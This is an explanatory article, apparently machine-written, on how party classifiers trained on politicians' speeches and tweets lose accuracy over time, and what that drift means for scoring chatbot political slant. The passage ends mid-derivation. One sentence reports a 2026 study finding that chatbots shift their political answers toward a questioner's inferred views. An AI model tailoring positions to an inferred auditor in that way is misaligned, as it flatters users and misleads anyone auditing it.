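# Do party classifiers trained on past political speech stay valid, and what does their drift mean for measuring political slant in chatbots?

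## What a party classifier is and what it means for one to stay valid

A party classifier is a computer program that takes a text and predicts which political party its author belongs to. It learns from examples, nearly always speeches by politicians, because parliaments publish what their members say and each member's party is public. Political scientists and economists first used such programs to study legislatures. They have since applied the same or similar programs to newspapers, online comments and the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge whether these lean left or right.

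A party classifier trained on speeches from 2005 keeps scoring texts by the vocabulary of that year, even as political language changes. How much that matters depends on what its users want from it and what they mean by "valid."

### From speeches to a prediction

Most of the simpler classifiers keep little about a speech beyond which words occur in it and how often. *Read My Lips* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2018) did this with US Senate speeches from 1995 to 2014. It removed punctuation and very common words, cut each remaining word to its stem (so "vote", "votes" and "voted" count as one item), and kept only stems that occur more than 1,000 times in the whole collection. That left 5,090 stems out of roughly 387,000. Each row of the resulting data holds one senator's stem counts for one two-year session of Congress, along with the senator's party.

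Other researchers count two-word phrases, which are often more partisan than single words. A standard example is the US federal tax on the property of people who have died. Republicans in Congress much prefer "death tax" to "estate tax" because an estate tax sounds like something only the wealthy pay, as Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. In the debate over privatising Social Security, the US state pension, Democrats typically said "private accounts" and Republicans said "personal accounts". Yan, Das and colleagues use this example in *The Congressional Classification Challenge* to explain why the task is hard for people who don't follow politics.

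The speaker's party serves as the label, the answer the program is trained to reproduce. A large part of the method's appeal is that nobody has to read the speeches and judge how partisan they are. The program gives each word or phrase a weight, which might be positive if the phrase points to a Republican and negative if it points to a Democrat. In logistic regression, a common method, the weights can all start at zero. The program scores every training speech, compares the scores with the speakers' real parties, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. It repeats this until further shifts stop helping. Phrases that one party uses far more than the other tend to end up with large weights, while phrases that both use equally end up near zero.

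Suppose a classifier has learned just three weights (the numbers are invented), and someone gives it this sentence: "My colleagues call it the estate tax, but it is a death tax, and the death tax breaks up family farms."

| Phrase | Weight | Times in the sentence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "death tax" | +1.5 | 2 | +3.0 |
| "estate tax" | −1.0 | 1 | −1.0 |
| "gun violence" | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

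The contributions add up to +2.0. Logistic regression turns a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s), which gives about 0.88 for a score of 2.0. That is above one half, so the program predicts a Republican.

If a Democrat says "The death tax is a slogan," the score is +1.5 and the probability of a Republican is 0.82. The program is wrong because it counts the phrase without accounting for how the speaker uses it. Real word-count models make the same mistake. Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026), in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, found that theirs would assign a social democrat's speech to a right-wing party because it mentioned immigration, even if the speaker favoured it. They got better results from BERT, a neural language model already trained on a large body of general text, which represents each word based on the words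 around it. Researchers fine-tune such a model, meaning they train it further on the labelled speeches.

A few other methods are common in this literature. A support vector machine treats each text as a point in a space with one dimension per word and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the parties. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a senator used "Iraq" more than 100 times. Lasso regression penalizes nonzero weights, which removes most words and leaves a shorter list of partisan ones.

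### How to tell whether it works

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the program names the right party. It can mislead on its own, because if 70% of the texts come from Republicans, a program that always answers "Republican" is right 70% of the time. That figure is called the majority baseline, and a classifier has to beat it to show that it can use the text to tell the parties apart.

Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, tried to predict the party of members of Congress from the questions those members asked witnesses at committee hearings. Over all hearings, a BERT classifier reached 59.0% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 51.7%. It reached 72.5% in the House oversight committee, where the baseline was 70.2%, and 61.0% in the Veterans' Affairs committees, where the baseline was 50.3%. The Veterans' Affairs result is much stronger because it beat the baseline by 10.7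 points, compared with 2.3 points in the oversight committee.

With more than two parties, or parties of very unequal size, researchers usually report a score for each party as well. Sulollari and colleagues classified speeches from nine Austrian parties. When their model assigned a speech to the right-wing FPÖ, it was correct 55% of the time, which is its precision for that party. It found 66% of the speeches that FPÖ members gave, which is its recall. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.60, and is high only when both are high. For the party PILZ, F1 was 0.02. That failure would barely lower overall accuracy, since PILZ accounted for only 338 of about 86,000 speeches.

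The same study shows how much a classifier's performance depends on the amount of text. Single speeches were hard to classify, with F1 scores around 0.6 even for the large parties. When the researchers averaged the predictions over all of a member's speeches and left out the tenth of members who spoke least, the model predicted the right party for 88.6% of speakers.

All these figures should come from held-out testing, where the researcher keeps some texts out of training and measures accuracy only on those. In cross-validation, the researcher might cut the texts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been tested. Even then, the same speakers can appear in both the training and test sets. Diermeier and colleagues (2011), in *Language and Ideology in Congress*, reported 92% accuracy at telling the most liberal US senators from the most conservative,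 but 44 of the 50 senators in the test had already appeared in the training data, with the same label, from earlier Senates. Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010), in *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech*, commented on an earlier version of that work and suspected that such a classifier might recognise how particular people talk rather than what they believe. In their own first experiments, on the Canadian parliament, they merged all of a member's speeches into one document so that nobody could appear in both sets. Speakers' names in the text can also reveal their party. When Rudra and colleagues left them in, accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

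A classifier's training era is the span of years its training texts come from. Same-period accuracy is its accuracy on held-out texts from that era, and cross-period accuracy is its accuracy on texts from another period. The difference between them is the usual evidence of temporal drift, the change in a classifier's accuracy or scores when it is applied to texts from other years. Cross-period accuracy generally falls with distance in time, as Sapiro-Gheiler found for the Senate, but the comparison can mislead. A support vector machine trained on the Senate of 1997–98 scored 71.0% on held-out senators from that session and 82.5% on the session before. The most likely reason is that many of the same senators sat in both sessions, so the cross-period test included people whose speeches the classifier had trained on. The real drop in accuracy between neighbouring years may therefore be larger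 than the measured one.

### Three claims behind the word "valid"

Someone who says a party classifier is still valid may mean that it still predicts party, that it measures ideology (a more Republican score indicates a more conservative speaker), or that it measures slant in texts whose author has no party. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, so Grimmer and Stewart (2013), in *Text as Data*, a standard guide to automated methods for political texts, ask for validation specific to each problem.

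The claim about party is the easy one to test, because the roll of members records every speaker's party in any year. Anyone with newer speeches can use it to check whether an old classifier still works on them.

Ideology is harder to label than party, so researchers usually use party as a stand-in for how left-wing or right-wing a speaker is. Hirst and colleagues noticed that *Classifying Party Affiliation from Political Speech* (Yu, Kaufmann and Diermeier, 2008) used "party classifier" and "ideology classifier" almost interchangeably. For the US Congress, researchers can check party against a separate measure of ideology called DW-NOMINATE. This procedure, from the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, positions legislators using only their recorded votes. *About the project*, a page on Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, compares the result to a road map on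 which the distance between two legislators shows how similar their voting records are. The main dimension runs from liberal, near −1, to conservative, near +1.

The stand-in works almost perfectly between the parties but badly within them. When Sapiro-Gheiler split senators at the midpoint of the main dimension, the split matched their party in 99.11% of cases. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on the floor speeches of members of the House of Representatives in 2013 and 2014. It separated the parties with an AUC of 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of ranking a random Republican as more Republican than a random Democrat. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Within each party, however, its scores were only very weakly related to how far to the right members voted. The scores for members' speeches also had almost no relation, within each party, to the scores for the same members' press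 releases.

The more natural explanation for this is that a classifier trained only to tell two parties apart doesn't need to order the members within each party correctly. It may not even separate the parties by ideology, since a party's members share other things, such as being in government or in opposition. Another possible cause is the voting scores themselves. DW-NOMINATE doesn't account for protest votes, as the online guide *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* explains, so a legislator such as Bernie Sanders can get an unexpected score. Yan and colleagues found that DW-NOMINATE agreed well within each party with an ideology measure based on who follows each legislator on Twitter, which makes this cause less likely. But it didn't agree well with a measure based on campaign donations, so the voting scores can't be fully ruled out.

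When a text's author has no party, as with a chatbot, there is no party roll or voting record to check the classifier's score against. The nearest evidence comes from human texts. Yan and colleagues applied classifiers trained on the Congressional Record, the published proceedings of Congress, to opinion websites and political wikis with an obvious side. Their logistic regression had an AUC of 0.83 on congressional speech, 0.67 on articles from the left-leaning Salon and the right-leaning Townhall, and 0.49, no better than chance, on a conservative and a liberal wiki. The training and test texts came from the same year, so time cannot explain the loss. This is domain shift, a difference in the kind of text rather than its date. A chatbot's answer is arguably further from a floor speech than a newspaper column is.

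Without a known right answer, researchers can only compare one measure with another. Wang and colleagues scored millions of Reddit comments with phrase weights from Congress, and their scores had positive but modest correlations with those of seven other classifiers. Measures of chatbots can disagree more. Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared 66 language models with Swiss parties and found that the models leaned left of centre on abstract questionnaires but took centrist positions on actual referendum proposals. Answers also seem to depend on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that they shifted substantially when cues suggested the questioner was a conservative Republican. These chatbot studies used questions and votes, not party classifiers, but they make it hard to assume that a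 chatbot has one true slant that the right measure would find.

### The ruler and the chatbot

Even if nobody can say what a score of −1.0 means for a chatbot, a classifier might still serve the more modest purpose of tracking change. One could keep its phrases and weights fixed and check whether the score changes from one release (a dated version of the chatbot, or of the language model behind it) to the next. This could show whether the chatbot's slant has changed, provided that the relationship between score and slant stays the same across releases.

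The toy classifier shows how that condition could fail. One release of a chatbot might say "estate tax" once in an answer about inheritance and score −1.0. The next release, trained on newer text, makes the same argument with a newer phrase that Democrats have since taken up. The classifier has no weight for that phrase, so the score is 0. The chatbot's score has moved a full point to the right because the old weights no longer match current political speech, even though the politics of the answer and the weights themselves are unchanged.

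Does a party classifier measure slant the same way from one chatbot release to the next? The evidence that classifiers decay comes from the speech and posts of politicians, whose party anyone can look up. Applying that evidence to chatbots requires an inference, and how safe it is depends first on how quickly classifiers decay.

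## How fast accuracy falls as the years pass

The three most direct tests of whether party classifiers lose accuracy over time date from 2008, 2018 and 2021. All three used the words of American politicians, and all three found that accuracy fell. Their methods are old by the standards of 2026, but later researchers have mostly reused their data or taken their findings as given. We can calculate a yearly rate of decline from two of the tests. The two rates differ by a factor of about five, and much of that gap comes from choices about who appears in the test and what stays fixed.

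### From the House to the Senate

Yu and colleagues trained party classifiers on 2005 speeches from the House of Representatives and applied them to speeches from the Senate. The classifiers worked on Senate speeches from the same year, although classifiers trained on Senate speeches did not work on House speeches. The House classifiers were more accurate on recent Senate speeches than on older ones. Yu and colleagues thought this might be because the issues before Congress, or the ideological make-up of its members, had changed.

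A classifier trained on House speeches can't do well on old Senate speeches just because its training data included the same people. Nobody sits in both chambers at once, and very few people who spoke in the Senate in the 1990s were members of the House in 2005. Senators and representatives do speak under different rules and at different lengths, which causes some domain shift. But that difference would affect every year's Senate speeches, so it probably didn't cause the trend.

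Yu and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and changed the speeches, so some of the apparent decay may come from older speeches being harder to classify, not from the classifier's age. Yan and colleagues cite research showing that it has become easier in recent years to tell a member's party from a fragment of speech, so even a classifier trained on the older speeches might have struggled with them. The test also only applies a newer classifier to older speeches, while most people who use an old classifier apply it to newer text.

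### Ten Senates in every combination

Sapiro-Gheiler tested both directions. For each of the ten Senate sessions from 1995–96 to 2013–14, Sapiro-Gheiler trained a separate classifier and then tested it on all ten, repeating the exercise with four methods. The support vector machine gives the most readable results, because its same-session figures come only from held-out senators. (The same-session figures for lasso regression include senators from the training data, which makes them look far too good.)

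The averages below are a calculation from the published support-vector results, grouped by the distance between the training session and the test session.

| Years between sessions | Pairs in each direction | Tested on later sessions | Tested on earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same session) | 10 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 9 | 74% | 78% |
| 4 | 8 | 70% | 72% |
| 6 | 7 | 66% | 66% |
| 8 | 6 | 63% | 61% |
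| 10 | 5 | 63% | 60% |
| 12 | 4 | 58% | 62% |
| 14 | 3 | 53% | 57% |
| 16 | 2 | 51% | 63% |
| 18 | 1 | 50% | 54% |

When classifiers are tested on later sessions, accuracy falls by about 11 points over eight years, and after sixteen years it is no better than a coin toss. The bottom rows are weak evidence, because the 18-year figure for later sessions comes from one classifier tested on one Senate. Each test also covers only about 100 senators, so chance alone could easily move one figure by four or five points.

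The exact accuracy levels are also a little uncertain. Sapiro-Gheiler tested each support vector machine on the ten sessions both separately and together, and accuracy on the combined sessions was eight to ten percentage points higher than the average of the separate results. Sapiro-Gheiler doesn't explain the difference, so the general trend is more reliable than any particular percentage.

The averages are also much smoother than the figures behind them. Of the seven forward pairs that are six years apart, the four that end in 2007–08 or earlier have an average accuracy of 72%, and the three that end later average 58%. At eight years, the pairs that end by 2007–08 average 70% and the rest average 57%. The classifier trained on the 1995–96 Senate was right about 71% of the time both on its own session and on the session ten years later. Its accuracy then fell to 65% on the 2007–08 Senate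 and 48% on the 2009–10 Senate.

Classifiers trained on any of the sessions from 1995 to 2006 also did poorly, averaging 56% accuracy on the three Senates from 2009 to 2014. Democrats and their allies held between 53 and 60 of the 100 seats in those years, so always guessing "Democrat" would have been about as accurate.

Much of the loss in accuracy came in one step, around the time the presidency passed from a Republican to a Democrat in January 2009. An average annual loss would obscure this step because it combines a long period of little change with a short period of large change. Testing a 1995 classifier in 2005 would have shown that it was still accurate and given no warning of the later drop.

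Distance in time also doesn't fully explain accuracy when classifiers are tested on earlier speech. The classifier trained on 2009–10 averaged 51% on the six Senates from 1995 to 2006, while the one trained on 2011–12 averaged 68% despite being two years further away. Some training eras seem to produce classifiers that are more accurate on other years, but with one classifier per session it is hard to say why.

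### Why neighbouring sessions look too easy

The overlap of senators that inflated the 1997–98 classifier's accuracy also affected the averages. Because of how Sapiro-Gheiler ran the tests, classifiers averaged higher accuracy on the session just before their training session (78%) than on the training session itself (75%).

Sapiro-Gheiler used cross-validation with ten groups of senators, which produced ten versions of each classifier. In the same-session test, each version classified only the senators it had not trained on. In the tests on other sessions, all ten versions classified every senator, and Sapiro-Gheiler averaged their results.

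For a senator who served in both 1997–98 and 1999–2000, nine of the ten versions trained on 1997–98 had that senator's speeches in their training data, labelled with the correct party. Those versions can classify the senator's 1999 speeches correctly from personal habits, such as a favourite expression or frequent mentions of a home state. Sapiro-Gheiler calls these tests "quasi-in-sample".

Senators serve six-year terms, and only about a third of the seats are up for election every two years, so most senators sit in consecutive sessions. The overlap shrinks as the sessions get further apart, so it helps the classifier most when the language has had the least time to change.

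The effect is even clearer with naive Bayes, a method that treats the count of each word as separate evidence for one party or the other. By the same calculation from the published figures, the naive Bayes classifiers averaged 65% accuracy on their own sessions, 74% on the next session, and 62% eight years later. The first two figures alone would give the false impression that classifiers improve with age.

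The overlap hides some of the early decay, so accuracy probably falls more over the first two or four years than the table shows. It also makes the later decline look steeper than the change in language alone would, because fewer of the senators the classifier was trained on remain as the gap grows. The overlap has less effect on the comparison between the same-session figure and the longest gaps, since no senator overlaps in the same-session test and only a few veterans remain after sixteen or eighteen years. If anything, those veterans make the total loss look slightly too small.

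Sulollari and colleagues avoided speaker overlap by keeping all of each Austrian speaker's speeches in either the training data or the test data. But they mixed speeches from 1996 to 2018 in both, so the classifier always had training examples from around the same time as the test speeches, and their results don't measure drift. A test that separated training and test data by both speaker and year would show how much of the decline in the Senate comes from changes in language. The House-to-Senate comparison by Yu and colleagues comes closest to such a test.

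### Single tweets, with the test year held fixed

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) studied much shorter texts in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*. They collected tweets that US politicians wrote between 2015 and 2020, leaving out independents, politicians who had changed party and suspended accounts. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on one year's tweets at a time to predict the author's party from a single tweet.

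They reported macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two parties, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trained on tweets from | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

With a gap of five years, both classifiers became useless. If one party wrote two thirds of the tweets, as was roughly the case in each of these years, tossing a coin for every tweet would give a macro F1 of about 49. (The larger party was the Republicans in 2015 and the Democrats in 2020, and that reversal probably accounts for some of the loss.)

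The 2015 classifier loses 43 points between 2015 and 2020, as the top row of the table shows. But even the classifier trained on 2020 tweets reached only 78.0 on tweets from that year, so these seem to have been harder to classify in the first place. Comparing the two classifiers on the same 2020 tweets, in the last column, avoids this problem because they differ only in training year. The gap there is 78.0 − 48.4 = 29.6 points. The other 13.4 points of the apparent decay reflect the difference between the 2015 and 2020 scores when the training and test years match.

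In the House-to-Senate test, older speeches may have been harder for any classifier. Luu and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the test year fixed and varying the training year. The Senate data allow the same check, and accuracy still falls as the training data get older. On the 2013–14 Senate, the support vector machine scored 79% when trained on the previous session, 58% when trained on 2007–08, and 50% when trained on 1995–96.

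The top row is still informative, because anyone who keeps one classifier and applies it year after year will see its accuracy fall by the full 43 points. The column shows how much of that drop they could have avoided by training on newer tweets.

To get a single rate from all the combinations of years, Luu and colleagues defined a temporal degradation score. Let S(t′→t) be the score of a classifier trained on year t′ and tested on year t. They calculate

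D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

The part in brackets compares a classifier from the wrong year with one from the right year. The sign term is +1 if the training year comes after the test year and −1 if it comes before. Losses grow on both sides of the test year, forming a V, and the best straight line through a V is roughly flat. The sign term flips one arm of the V so that the values lie along a single rising line, whose slope is the number of points lost per year. Luu and colleagues fit a line for each test year by least squares and then average the slopes.

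The four numbers in the table are enough for a rough version:

- **Test year 2020:** D(2015→2020) = −(48.4 − 78.0) × (−1) = −29.6, and D(2020→2020) = 0. The line rises by 29.6 points over five years, or 5.9 points a year.
- **Test year 2015:** D(2020→2015) = −(45.8 − 91.4) × 1 = 45.6, and D(2015→2015) = 0. That is 9.1 points a year.

The average is 7.5 points a year. Luu and colleagues got 7.72 when they also used every year in between, with a correlation of 0.98 between distance in time and loss. The decline on Twitter looked nearly linear, unlike the sudden drop in the Senate.

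They ran the same analysis on seven other tasks, and the party task decayed fastest. The slowest to decay was predicting the star ratings in Yelp reviews of restaurants and other food businesses, which lost only 0.26 points a year, so the words people use to praise a meal evidently don't change much in six years.

A comparison between two tasks on Twitter is more informative about politics. Performance at deciding whether a name in a tweet referred to a person, an organisation or a place fell by 0.96 points a year, about an eighth of the loss on the party task. New slang and new topics would presumably affect both tasks, so most of the decay on the party task must come from something more specific, such as changes in the relation between words and parties or in the share of tweets from each party.

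Speaker overlap could be a problem here too, because Luu and colleagues describe no step to prevent the same politician's tweets from appearing in both the training and test data. Part of the 2015 score of 91.4 may come from recognising particular accounts, and part of the later decline may come from politicians leaving office.

### Larger models, and a different kind of label

Newer language models might hold up better, since they come with a much broader knowledge of language. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (Nylund, Gururangan and Smith, 2023) repeated the party task with three sizes of T5, a family of models from Google. The sizes ranged from about 60 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

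The smallest T5 model had a macro F1 of 59 on tweets from 2020 when trained on data from 2015, compared with 80 when trained on data from 2020. This 21-point gap is smaller than the one for GPT-2. Over all pairs of years, the degradation score was about 8 points a year for the smallest model and about 7 for the two larger ones. Nylund and colleagues also expressed the loss as a percentage of the average score in each test year, which gave 10.5% a year for the smallest model and 7.7% for the largest. Size helped a bit more by this measure, but the improvement is modest for a model fifty times larger.

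The largest model also did worse on the middle years of the period when it was trained on a different year. On tests from 2016 to 2019, it averaged 83 when trained on the same year as the test, 69 when trained on 2015, and 70 when trained on 2020.

In *TARDIS*, which develops a way to correct for drift, Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the small T5 models that Nylund and colleagues had already trained, using the same collection of tweets. Before any correction, the models averaged 69.4% accuracy over the different training years. This figure is useful because it is plain accuracy, but the shared models and tweets mean it isn't independent confirmation. A large part of the modern evidence therefore rests on one set of politicians over six unusually turbulent years.

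Nobody seems to have published the same test with a leading language model from 2025 or 2026. Such a model might do better, since its general training would include a lot of text about politics in the years after the classifier's training data ends. The T5 results give some reason for doubt, because even the largest T5 model still showed most of the decay. But that model has only 3 billion parameters, which is small today, so we shouldn't assume that every model would lose 7 points a year.

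A recent study of party manifestos shows that some political classifiers do last. Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, trained models on 1,005 election manifestos from 2000 to 2018 and tested them on 147 manifestos from 2019 to 2023. Human coders had labelled every sentence by its content, and the researchers grouped these labels into "left", "right" and "other". A manifesto's position is then

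(R − L) / (R + L + O)

where the letters stand for the number of sentences of each kind. The best models ranked the newer manifestos almost as the human coders did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The most important difference is probably the label. The coding scheme counts a sentence that calls for lower taxes as right-wing regardless of who wrote it or when. A party classifier has to learn which party tends to say such things, and that can change even if the sentence's meaning doesn't. Golub and Padó also had nineteen years of training texts rather than one, and they ranked long documents, in which individual mistakes can cancel out. Their models misclassified more than 30% of the left and right sentences but still ranked whole manifestos well.

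Their result is limited as evidence of stability, though. They didn't report how well the models ranked held-out manifestos from 2000 to 2018, so the 0.88 has no same-period figure to compare with. A rank correlation also reflects only the order of the manifestos, so the models' tendency to give scores on the correct side of zero but too close to it doesn't lower the correlation. That error matters to anyone who wants to know how far a text leans, and not just which of two texts leans further.

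### Why there is no single rate

The evidence that accuracy falls over time is stronger than the evidence for how fast it falls. Accuracy declines on both speeches and tweets, and with both simple word counts and neural networks. Yan and colleagues also found a decline outside politicians' own words. They trained a classifier on 2006 articles from the opinion websites Salon and Townhall and tested it on each year from 2007 to 2014. The AUC was 0.87 in 2007 and fell considerably as the articles got newer. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the articles, so a change in the number of articles from each side couldn't have caused this by itself. Because of the decline, Yan and colleagues trained and tested only within the same year when they compared speeches, news sites and wikis.

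Classifiers also lose accuracy on texts older than their training data. A classifier trained on tweets from 2020 did as badly on tweets from 2015 as one trained on 2015 did on 2020, and the Senate classifiers lost accuracy on earlier sessions as well as later ones. Retraining a classifier on the latest speeches makes it better suited to recent speech but less suited to the texts it used to score, which matters to anyone studying an old archive with a new classifier.

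But it would be wrong to average the rates, because the two studies used different measures and gave their classifiers very different amounts of text. The Senate classifiers lost about 1.4 points of accuracy a year over the first eight years, and the tweet classifiers lost about 7.7 points of macro F1 a year. Sapiro-Gheiler's classifiers had everything a senator said in two years, while Luu and colleagues' had one tweet. In a large body of speech, a few phrases can shift from one party to the other without changing the overall classification.

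More text does not guarantee accuracy, however. Over thousands of words, errors in different directions cancel out, but errors accumulate if many words shift towards the same party at once. The 1995–96 classifier got most senators in 2009–10 wrong, even with two years of speech from each.

The studies also differ in how far accuracy could fall. A tweet classifier that starts at 78 and loses 7.7 points a year reaches the level of a coin toss in about four years, and its accuracy can't keep falling at that rate afterward. The estimated rate depends on the period studied as well. The Senate figures from 1995 to 2006 alone would suggest that classifiers lose very little accuracy over time.

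If a classifier trained on speeches from 2005 is used in 2026, the gap is 21 years, longer than any in these tests. Its owner can't work out its current accuracy from the published rates and would need to test it on speeches from 2026, preferably by politicians who weren't in the training data.

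## What changes in political language

A party classifier can lose accuracy for three reasons. Politicians can start using new words, one party can start producing a larger share of the texts, and a phrase that was typical of one party can become typical of the other. These changes cause different kinds of errors, so it matters which one caused the drop in accuracy.

Symbols make the three easier to keep apart. Let x be a text, y its author's party and t the year. The joint distribution P_t(x, y) is the chance that a text picked at random from that year is x and comes from party y. It can be split in two ways:

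P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(y | x) = P_t(y) × P_t(x | y)

A party classifier uses its training texts to estimate P(y | x), the probability that the author of text x belongs to party y. Unless it is retrained, it keeps the estimate from its training era. P(x) is how common text x is, whoever produces it, and P(y) is party y's share of all texts. Statisticians call a change in P(x) covariate shift, a change in P(y) label shift, and a change in P(y | x) concept drift.

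### New words and dead ones

In 1987 and 1988, few phrases identified a Republican as well as "Judge Bork", Ronald Reagan's unsuccessful nominee to the Supreme Court. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019), a study of speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016, estimates that Republicans used the phrase 226 times in every 100,000 phrases and Democrats 14 times. A classifier trained on speeches from 1987 and 1988 would give the phrase a large weight, which would be almost useless once Congress stopped talking about Bork.

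A word-count classifier also misses partisan phrases that are newer than its training data. Felag, Correia and Rocha found in *Discourse Polarization Increasing in Congressional Speeches* that Republicans said "Obamacare" in 2017 speeches where Democrats said "Affordable Care Act". Congress passed that law in 2010, so a classifier trained on speeches from 2005 has no weight for either name.

In both cases the text contains fewer phrases that the classifier can use. Its scores move towards the value it gives a text with no partisan phrases, and it makes more mistakes about both parties. These mistakes can still be skewed towards one party. If most of the phrases that fell out of use were Democratic, the weighted phrases still in use are mostly Republican, and the classifier scores everyone as more Republican.

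Luu and colleagues measured this kind of change in their politicians' tweets by comparing the 10,000 most frequent words from each year and counting how many any two years shared. Years close together shared more words. The overlap correlated with the party classifiers' F1 scores at 0.84, compared with 0.14 for predicting Yelp ratings. But the correlation doesn't show that new vocabulary caused the errors, because party shares and the leanings of phrases also had more time to change between distant years.

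In a more informative experiment from the same study, Luu and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra training on unlabelled tweets from 2020, to familiarise it with the newer language, before fine-tuning it on the labelled tweets from 2015. Its score on politicians' tweets from 2020 rose only from 48.4 to 50.8, while a model fine-tuned on labelled tweets from 2020 scored 78.0. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the words of 2020 wasn't the main problem, although the unlabelled tweets were a random selection from Twitter and may have contained little political language.

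### When one party writes more of the texts

In 2015, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the data that Luu and colleagues used. By 2020 the ratio had reversed. This affects a classifier even if neither party changes its language at all, as Bayes' rule shows:

P(R | x) / P(D | x) = [P(x | R) / P(x | D)] × [P(R) / P(D)]

The left side is the odds that the author is a Republican. The first factor on the right depends on the wording of the tweet, and the second depends only on how many tweets each party writes. When the second factor goes from 2 to 1/2, the correct odds for every tweet fall to a quarter of what they were.

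Suppose a classifier trained in 2015 gives a tweet a 75% chance of being Republican, which is odds of 3 to 1. With the party shares of 2020, the correct odds are a quarter of that, 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. The classifier therefore predicts a Republican when a Democrat is more likely. It does the same for every tweet it scores between 50% and 80%, so all the extra errors are Democrats classified as Republicans. If the new party shares are known, these errors are easy to correct by subtracting the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4, from every log-odds score.

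A rough calculation suggests that the change in party shares explains a minor part of the measured decline, though the result depends on the assumption that each party's scores follow a bell curve of the same width. The example has 300 tweets from 2020, 100 by Republicans and 200 by Democrats. A classifier using the correct party shares might identify 64 of the Republican tweets and 178 of the Democratic ones, for a macro F1 of 77, close to the real figure of 78.0. With the 2015 shares, the same classifier would identify 89 Republican tweets and 129 Democratic ones, and its macro F1 would be 72. That is a loss of about 5 points, while the gap that Luu and colleagues measured on the 2020 tweets was nearly 30.

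Two of Luu and colleagues' other tasks also suggest that performance doesn't fall mainly because the shares of the different answers change. In one, a model had to tell whether an article came from Fox News, the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*, and the researchers kept the number of articles from each outlet equal. A model trained on articles from 2009–10 still scored only 52.4 on those from 2015–16, against 88.2 for one trained on the later period. In the other, a model had to identify how a news article framed its subject. The shares of the different answers changed a lot, yet performance fell by only about one point a year, though it was low to begin with and so had less room to fall.

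Changes in party shares are even less likely to explain Sapiro-Gheiler's Senate results, because each senator counts once per session and the balance of seats shifted much less than the balance of tweets.

### Phrases that change sides

A phrase can also stay in use while the party that says it more often changes. The table gives estimates by Gentzkow and colleagues of how often each party said two common phrases, per 100,000 phrases spoken. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the chance that a speaker who uses the phrase is a Republican, if both parties speak equally often.

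| Phrase | Years | Republicans | Democrats | Chance of a Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "human rights" | 1967–68 | 7 | 44 | 14% |
| "human rights" | 1987–88 | 101 | 78 | 56% |
| "American people" | 1987–88 | 97 | 109 | 47% |
| "American people" | 2007–08 | 230 | 278 | 45% |
| "American people" | 2015–16 | 327 | 205 | 61% |

"Human rights" went from a strong sign of a Democrat to a weak sign of a Republican in twenty years. "American people" switched parties in only eight years. That phrase is always a weak sign of party by itself, but politicians use it so often that even a small weight adds up over a long speech. "Tax relief" and "minimum wage" also switched between the parties before each became strongly associated with one party in the 1990s and 2000s.

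When a phrase switches parties, its old weight pushes the score toward the wrong party every time someone uses it. A phrase that dies out does less damage because its weight stops affecting scores. The correction for party shares doesn't fix the switched phrases, because it moves every score by the same amount and each of these phrases needs its own new weight.

A phrase may shift from one party to another because its use depends more on who holds power than on ideology, as Sapiro-Gheiler suggested for "budget" and "veto". It may also shift because its meaning changes. *Words are Malleable* (2017), a study of speeches in the British parliament, found that party classifiers were least accurate on the speeches with the most words whose meanings were unstable.

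No study seems to have measured how much each kind of change contributes to the decay of a party classifier. Luu and colleagues distinguished changes in language from changes in the relation between texts and labels, but they thought the two were hard to separate and did not try. Their data suggest that the main cause is change in the relation between phrases and parties, since extra training on unlabelled text barely helped and changes in party shares probably account for only a few points. This change includes old phrases that have switched parties and new phrases whose party the classifier could not have learned. New phrases are also partly a change in language, or covariate shift, which is one reason the two kinds of change are hard to separate even in principle.

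### Party has become easier to guess

All this might suggest that the parties' language has become harder to tell apart. In Congress the opposite has happened.

Gentzkow and colleagues define partisanship through an imaginary observer who knows exactly how often each party uses every phrase. The observer starts out thinking that a speaker is equally likely to be a Republican or a Democrat, hears one phrase, and updates. Partisanship is the probability that the observer can then expect to assign to the speaker's true party. If q_j^R and q_j^D are the shares of Republican and Democratic speech that consist of phrase j, hearing it makes the probability of a Republican

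ρ_j = q_j^R / (q_j^R + q_j^D)

and partisanship is

π = ½ Σ q_j^R ρ_j + ½ Σ q_j^D (1 − ρ_j)

where the sums run over all phrases.

Suppose politicians used only two phrases. Republicans say "death tax" 60% of the time and "estate tax" 40% of the time, and Democrats do the reverse. An observer who hears "death tax" assigns a probability of 0.6 to the speaker being a Republican. Partisanship, π, is the average probability the observer assigns to the speaker's true party, which here is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. An observer who always named the likelier party would be right 60% of the time, so π isn't directly comparable with a classifier's accuracy.

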